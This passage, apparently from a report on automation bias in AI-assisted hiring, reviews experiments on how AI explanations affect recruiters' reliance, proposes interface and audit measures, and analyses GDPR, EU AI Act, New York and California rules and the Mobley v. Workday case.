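Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this on a simplified hiring task with 752 online participants. Participants decided whether to hire applicants who had ratings for education and experience, using ten past decisions as a guide. After 20 rounds, they also received a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. The formula that determined the correct answers gave this rating the most weight, so participants had a good reason to override the AI. In every round, they made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

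The groups differed in how much of the AI's reasoning they saw.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People who saw the AI's reasoning made less use of information that only they had. This happened even though everyone judged first. Because no group skipped that step, the experiment can't show whether it reduced the problem. The difference in gains may also overstate the harm, because the groups that saw the reasoning started from a higher level. Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information.

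A recruiter who knows that the new hire must start on Monday is in a similar position. Telling her what the software leaves out would be sensible, but participants in this experiment had that information and still agreed with the AI more after seeing its reasoning.

Other studies, none of them on hiring, have found mixed results on whether explanations help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports, from an exploratory analysis, that explanations from a language model increased reliance largely when the AI was wrong, and that accuracy did not change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people more likely to follow right advice without measurably reducing how often they overrode wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares explanations with a simple display of the AI's predicted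 probability.

| Study | Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | Probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |

The differences in the second study were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. If they were real, explanations would give better results than probabilities only when the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. Neither study found that explanations made people better at rejecting wrong advice. An employer could still benefit from explanations if its software is accurate and its recruiters ignore the software too often, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did.

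Human resources managers may also like explanations that they don't understand. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 managers in Germany a dashboard modelled on a real product. On the original, the top-ranked applicant had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the applicants below, and nothing on the screen explained why. Each manager assessed a plain version and then one with an added explanation, and answered five factual questions about each.

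All three types of explanation raised managers' ratings of the dashboard by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But stating the ranking criteria reduced the number of questions they answered correctly. Among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, for example, the average fell from 2.7 to 2.2. Descriptions of what would have changed the result also made this group do worse, and did not significantly help anyone else.

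Listing the important features improved understanding only among managers who rated their knowledge of AI as high. Their average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4, but it had started unusually low for no clear reason, so part of the rise may be a return to normal. Everyone saw the plain version first, so tiredness may explain some of the declines. The experiment did not measure hiring choices.

Some of the disagreement may come from how easily people can check an explanation. According to a literature summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A recruiter can check "No payroll certificate found" by opening the résumé, but to check "Strong leadership potential" she would have to assess the applicant from scratch. A fair test in hiring would need several versions of the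 same tool. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people who work alone with people who see a bare prediction, a prediction with reasons linked to the evidence, or a system that sometimes declines to recommend anyone.

### Hiding scores and shuffling close candidates

Hiding the scores removes the number that a recruiter might anchor on. But if the list stays in the same order, she can still infer who scored best, and the applicants at the top keep the advantage of their position. Buçinca's click-to-see design is the closest of these tests to a hidden score, and it did about as well as the other forcing designs. But its participants were choosing ingredients rather than applicants, and they could reveal the advice whenever they liked.

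Randomizing the order within score bands directly addresses the effect of list position. Suppose 20 payroll applicants score between 78 and 82, and the software can't reliably tell them apart. An employer could show them as one group and shuffle them for each recruiter, giving each applicant a 1 in 20 chance of appearing first. Nobody in the group would be placed lower because of a one-point difference, and applicants with clearly higher scores would still come earlier.

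The nearest evidence from hiring is the TaskRabbit experiment, where women received more of the first choices when workers were listed in random order than when they were listed in TaskRabbit's order. The experiment shuffled the whole list, including workers with clearly different records. Shuffling only close candidates would probably change fewer choices, but it would also be less likely to move a better candidate far down the list.

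*Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) presents a hiring prototype that accounts for uncertainty in rank without randomizing the order. It sorts applicants by expected rank, the average of the places they might occupy given the uncertainty in their scores. Someone equally likely to belong in 5th or 25th place would have an expected rank of 15. A second table lists the applicants whose assessments are least certain, and recruiters can choose how many to see. The reported test measured how well the ranking held up when the researchers added noise, not whom recruiters chose.

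Other changes to the screen make checking easier. For example, showing full profiles led participants in the European shortlisting experiment to choose more often from the bottom half of the list.

### Requiring reasons and planting errors

Recruiters who have to write down why they chose someone may notice that their only reason is the score. But if the software requires a reason only when a recruiter overrules it, agreeing is quicker, so the requirement encourages the uncritical agreement it was meant to prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends asking for reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. It does not test this recommendation on recruiters.

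The closest result in hiring comes from Kupfer's responsibility group, who expected to explain their reasoning afterwards but did not check significantly more. Requiring a written reason for each applicant would be a stronger demand, but at one minute each, reasons for all 170 applicants would take nearly three hours. A hurried recruiter could also paste in the software's own explanation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

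Organisations can plant errors in a ranking to test whether recruiters check it, instead of just asking them to. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose exercises in which an organisation deliberately gives people faulty AI advice to see whether they recognise the mistakes. Their main example is healthcare, and they do not report a trial of the drills. Kupfer and colleagues similarly suggest that software should contain deliberate errors and point them out when users miss them. They cite process control experiments in which people who had met a system's errors in training relied on it less afterwards. People who rely on a system less may also reject its good advice, so drills should include good advice too.

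For the payroll job, an employer could add two fictitious applicants with high scores, one with an expired certificate and one who deserves the score. A recruiter who checks the applications would reject only the first, whereas one who simply trusts or distrusts high scores would treat both the same way. Because the applicants are fictitious, no real person would lose an interview because of the test. A single planted error would reveal little, because a recruiter who misses 40% of errors still has a 60% chance of catching it. The same recruiter would have only about an 8% chance of catching five in a row.

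An employer could also give a strong fictitious applicant a score that is far too low, placing them at rank 140. Unlike an error near the top of the list, this would test whether anyone reads that far down.

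## What the law makes of calling a ranking a decision aid

Suppose a firm receives 400 applications for one job. Software ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 20 and invites five applicants to an interview, and the firm rejects everyone else. The firm says the software is only a decision aid and that humans decide. That is true of the 20 applications the recruiter read, but her only decision about the other 380 was not to read them.

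Some legal duties apply only when software decides alone, while others apply as soon as it influences a decision. A recruiter's involvement can relieve the firm only of the first kind. Under discrimination law, the firm is responsible for how it selects people, whether it uses software, a recruiter or both.

### Decisions based "solely" on software

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The preamble cites online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so losing the chance of an interview probably counts as a significant effect.

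A firm may still let software decide if this is necessary to enter into a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A firm that relies on consent or on the need for a contract must let applicants ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 doesn't apply to the 20 applications the recruiter read, provided she really considered them. EU data protection authorities warned in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who approved the top five names without opening their applications would not meet this standard. The firm also fails to meet it for the other 380 applications, because nobody considered their data.

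Under the same guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated sifting to draw up a shortlist. The authorities thus treated the sifting itself as a decision that needed an exception, although humans would choose among the remaining candidates. A firm with 400 applications would find it harder to claim that exception, because reading them all at two minutes each would be feasible, taking about 13 hours. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision, which would help the firm if it became law.

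In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the difference between preparing a decision and making one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans and sent the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score, and it gave her only general information. The agency argued that it only prepared the decisions and the banks made them.

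The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

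The 380 applicants have a good argument that the firm drew strongly on the ranking, since everyone below 20th place lost the chance of an interview. The argument is weaker for someone in seventh place whose application the recruiter read and rejected. The firm could reply that it had time for only 20 applications, so 380 people would have missed out under any ranking, but the software determined which 380 they were.

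The Court's reasoning in SCHUFA about what counts as a decision seems to apply to rankings of job applicants, but the Court did not consider them. The case concerned credit scores that one company sold to another. A recruitment vendor, by contrast, often processes applications on the employer's behalf, and the employer may then be responsible for both the ranking and its use.

If Article 22 applies, the firm needs one of the exceptions and must give the 380 meaningful information about the logic involved. In another credit case (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually used to reach a person's result, and that providing only a formula is not enough.

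The firm has other duties under the GDPR even if Article 22 doesn't apply. It needs a lawful basis for processing the applications, and applicants can ask for copies of their data. Article 35 also requires an impact assessment before a company systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. The word "solely" does not appear in that requirement, so the recruiter's involvement doesn't remove the obligation.

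### Recruitment under the AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, lists AI systems as high-risk according to their intended purpose. The list includes systems intended for recruitment or selection, such as those that analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates. A system can be on this list even if a human always makes the final choice.

Calling the software a decision aid matters more under Article 6(3), which exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. One exemption covers systems that only perform a preparatory task for a later assessment. The preamble's examples include indexing files and translating documents. Software that converts résumés into a common layout might qualify.

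A firm that ranks applicants can rarely use this exemption, because a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. Software that ranks applicants by predicted suitability does this, whether the recruiter reads 20 applications or all 400.

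The Act does not cover every sorting tool, however. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A filter that rejects everyone who answers no to a question about the right to work would probably fall outside the Act, as would a tool that sorts candidates by years of experience.

Two duties would directly help the 380, and both expressly cover software that only assists. Article 26 requires a firm to tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the system's output ask for an explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision.

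Neither applies yet. The high-risk duties for recruitment were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. That date still stood in October 2026. Private firms may also keep using systems already on the market by then without meeting these duties, unless the design changes significantly.

### A duty to be aware of automation bias

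Article 14 of the Act requires providers, usually the vendors, to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and remain aware of automation bias. It singles out systems that give "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". The legislators therefore saw decision aids as a source of automation bias rather than a way to avoid it.

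Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act is, to their knowledge, the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it puts the duty on the right party. A vendor controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls other causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. In the example, the vendor did not decide that one recruiter would read 20 of 400 applications.

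Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read it together with Article 14, which does. Employers would then also have to make recruiters aware of the bias, to the extent that employers control its causes.

Enforcing either duty would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a vendor does not meet its duty merely by printing a warning, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, evidence of automation bias could count as evidence that the vendor had failed in its duty. A breach can carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

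But a regulator would first have to prove that the bias occurred. One bad decision rarely proves it, since the recruiter might have made the same choice without the software. Re-running the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, courts would have to rely on experts who review the conditions people worked under. For instance, an expert could check what recruiters had read about automation bias, or use time stamps to see whether they decided too quickly.

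It may also be unclear what an unbiased recruiter would have done. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which a vendor treats a selection process as potentially unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but the person overseeing the system may still judge the process fair. That person must also consider discrimination law, which in the EU has depended less on statistics and more on context. The example also involves so few candidates that inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

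The 380 unread applications pose almost the opposite problem. The software's log could easily show that nobody opened them, but not that the recruiter was unaware of automation bias. She may have known about it and stopped at 20 because she had a meeting. In that case, the 380 would have gone unread even if the vendor had made her fully aware of the bias. Warnings and reminders also did little to change how much people checked in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues.

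Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards accompanying the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. They also warn against overcorrection. A vendor that fears a fine for over-reliance might encourage recruiters to override the software more often, which would harm applicants whenever the software was right.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, argues that a decision process becomes equivalent to an automated one if the person accepts an output mainly because it came from a machine. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, published on 23 September 2025, lists as a common mistake the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises the system.

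The paper therefore proposes a "presumption of automation by default" wherever people rely heavily on recommendations. A firm would plan its oversight as if the software were making the decisions. With the 400 applications, it would find that nobody could catch a mistake at rank 300 before the rejection went out. Adding a reviewer would not be enough if that person rarely corrected biased advice, like the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

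The presumption is a recommendation, not a rule of law. The EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation and does not claim that every recommendation system makes automated decisions. The 380 could use its reasoning in an argument under Article 22, but could not sue the firm for ignoring the paper.

### New York City's test of weight

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in employment decisions. An employer that uses one must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

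The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly, so the law covers fewer rankings than the phrase suggests. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, a tool isn't covered if the recruiter gives its score 30% of the weight, experience 40% and qualifications 30%, but it would be if she swapped the weights for experience and the score.

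Few recruiters assign weights so explicitly, and a recruiter may not know how much the score influenced her. In New York, calling software a decision aid helps a firm most when the weighting is unclear, because the firm can then honestly describe the score as one factor among several and conclude that it needs no audit.

The term "decision aid" fits only the 20 applications the recruiter read. She chose which applications to open by rank alone, so the firm appears to have relied only on the output for the other 380. The firm might argue that it never made the determination about those applicants that the city's definition of screening requires, but that would be hard to maintain after rejecting them all.

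Even if the law applies, its audit may miss a disparity in whose applications the recruiter reads. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 160 women and 240 men apply, and half of each group score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 1, meaning no disparity. But if the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications and four are from women, the recruiter reads 2.5% of the women's applications and about 6.7% of the men's. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, and the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

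### Two definitions in California

California adopted two sets of regulations in 2025 that differ greatly in how they treat a human decision-maker. The state Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025, define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. One of their examples is software that screens résumés for particular terms. The firm's ranking clearly facilitates the recruiter's decision, so the firm can't avoid these regulations by saying that humans decide.

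The regulations apply existing discrimination law to such systems. An employer may not use a system that discriminates on a protected ground, subject to the usual defences. It must keep the system's data and other employment records for four years. Courts may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. Companies that screen applicants for an employer count as its agents, even if they do so partly through software.

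The other regulations come from the state's privacy agency and cover larger businesses. Firms that already use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. The human's role does matter under these rules, because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business decides without human involvement.

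A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The recruiter probably met these requirements for the 20 applications she read. She analysed nothing about the other 380, so the firm may owe those applicants a notice before it uses the software and, if they ask, information about how it used the output. But applicants may not be able to opt out, because the rules make an exception for some hiring tools that work as intended and don't discriminate.

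### Discrimination and the unread applications

US federal law on employment discrimination has no exception for decision aids. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it. This is called disparate impact. The employer can defend the method by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

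In the example, a woman's chance of having the recruiter read her application was 0.375 times a man's. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose the recruiter then interviews one of the four women and four of the 16 men whose applications she read. She has treated these two groups equally, interviewing 25% of each, but the final ratio is still 0.375 because she could not correct a disparity among applications she never saw.

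Correcting it among the top 20 might not protect the firm either. If she invited two women and three men, 1.25% of all the women and 1.25% of all the men would get an interview. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result did not excuse a test that had excluded a disproportionate number of Black employees earlier in the process. Nobody below 20th place could get an interview, so the ranking worked like the pass mark in that case.

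One vacancy would be weak evidence, because a random draw of 20 from these applicants would include four women or fewer about one time in 20. Over ten similar vacancies, having only 40 women among the 200 applications read would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Applicants therefore have a better case if they can combine evidence from many vacancies, but a rejected applicant seldom knows how the other applicants fared.

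EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination in selection, whether or not the employer uses software, but here too rejected applicants lack information. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant was not entitled to know whether the employer had hired someone else. It added, however, that a refusal to provide any information could help establish a presumption of discrimination.

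Two recent decisions show that an employer can also defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026, *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*).

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case tests whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin describes one application that he says he sent at 12:55 a.m. and the employer rejected less than an hour later. The timing suggests that no human read it, but a fixed rule could have rejected it as quickly as an AI.

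These are allegations, and as of November 2026 the court had not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Its rulings decide which claims may continue, mostly by assuming that the facts in the complaint are true.

In a statement to The Spokesman-Review for *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, Workday said that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control". But according to the complaint, Workday said on its website that the software could reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

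On 12 July 2024, Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. The federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, and she wrote that employers can't escape liability by delegating functions such as hiring to someone else. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally.

The ruling most relevant to the 380 is the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of 16 May 2025. In it, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age discrimination claim. Workday argued that it did not recommend or screen out applicants, so nobody belonged in such a group. The court answered that Mobley's claim concerned participation in the decision-making process, which is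 broader than automatic rejection.

Under the order, an applicant belongs in the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the software either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. A low score can therefore be enough, even if the recruiter could ignore it. If the firm in the example used Workday's AI, its low-ranked applicants over 40 could qualify even though a human made every final choice. The court left the parties to work out which scores count as recommendations.

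Applicants seeking a change in Workday's practices also don't have to show that they would have got the job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. A claim for damages may require more, which matters for someone ranked 300th who might have lost to better applicants anyway.

But under the order, Workday is no more responsible than a spreadsheet maker when its software sorts applicants only by criteria the employer chose. If the employer itself had told the software to put recent graduates first, older applicants might have a claim against the employer but not, on this theory, against Workday.

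Several rulings in 2026 kept the case going. Workday had argued that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts share that view. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the order's effect as "not much, carry on". Law360's case page for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reported on 6 July that the judge had refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately.

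On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own regulated activities. If the plaintiffs prove their allegations, saying that its customers decide would not give Workday a complete defence to those claims.

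The plaintiffs suing Workday may find it hard to prove a disparity because they can't use the company's own bias tests. On 29 May, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data, as Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. They argue that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex, Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. They also contend that Workday's tools apply common screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *Job Applicants Seek Class Certification In Mobley v. Workday AI Bias Suit*.

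Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the proposed classes, and the other asks the court to break up the age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer chooses which features to use and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined.

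Workday also compares employers that had turned on a disputed feature with employers that had not. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers in the first group and nearly 500 in the second. If applicants did equally badly with and without the feature, it would be hard to blame the software. But almost everyone who applies for hundreds of jobs is mostly rejected or ignored, so a small difference in interview rates could go unnoticed. A better test would compare how much worse older applicants do than younger ones in each group. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

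The court is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. In mid-November 2026, Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* reported that the court had not yet ruled on whether to break up the group. If Workday wins that motion, its members could still sue individually.

Workday's argument does little to protect its customers. If they make the hiring decisions, they are responsible for them and can't answer a discrimination claim by blaming the vendor. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies on 23 April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, which makes them less likely to bring such a claim. The order did not change the statutes, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue.

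### What the label can and cannot avoid

The table applies each rule to the firm with 400 applicants, assuming that the rule covers the firm's location and size.

| Rule | Can the firm avoid it because humans decide? | Position of the 380 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for applicants whom a human genuinely considers | Probably protected, by analogy with SCHUFA | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
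| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Yes, if a person analyses the output with other information and can change the decision | Probably entitled to notice and information | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, if the score doesn't outweigh every other criterion or overrule other conclusions | Probably covered, because only their rank counted | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |
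| GDPR, impact assessment | No | Protected indirectly, through the firm's duty to assess the risks | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | No, if the software profiles applicants | Entitled to notice, and to an explanation of a significant adverse decision | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| California employment regulations | No | Protected from discriminatory screening | In effect since 1 October 2025 |
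| Discrimination law, claim against the employer | No | Can sue, but must show evidence of discrimination | In force in the US and the EU |
| US discrimination law, claim against the vendor | Undecided | May have a claim if the vendor acted as the employer's agent | *Mobley* hearing due on 9 March 2027 |
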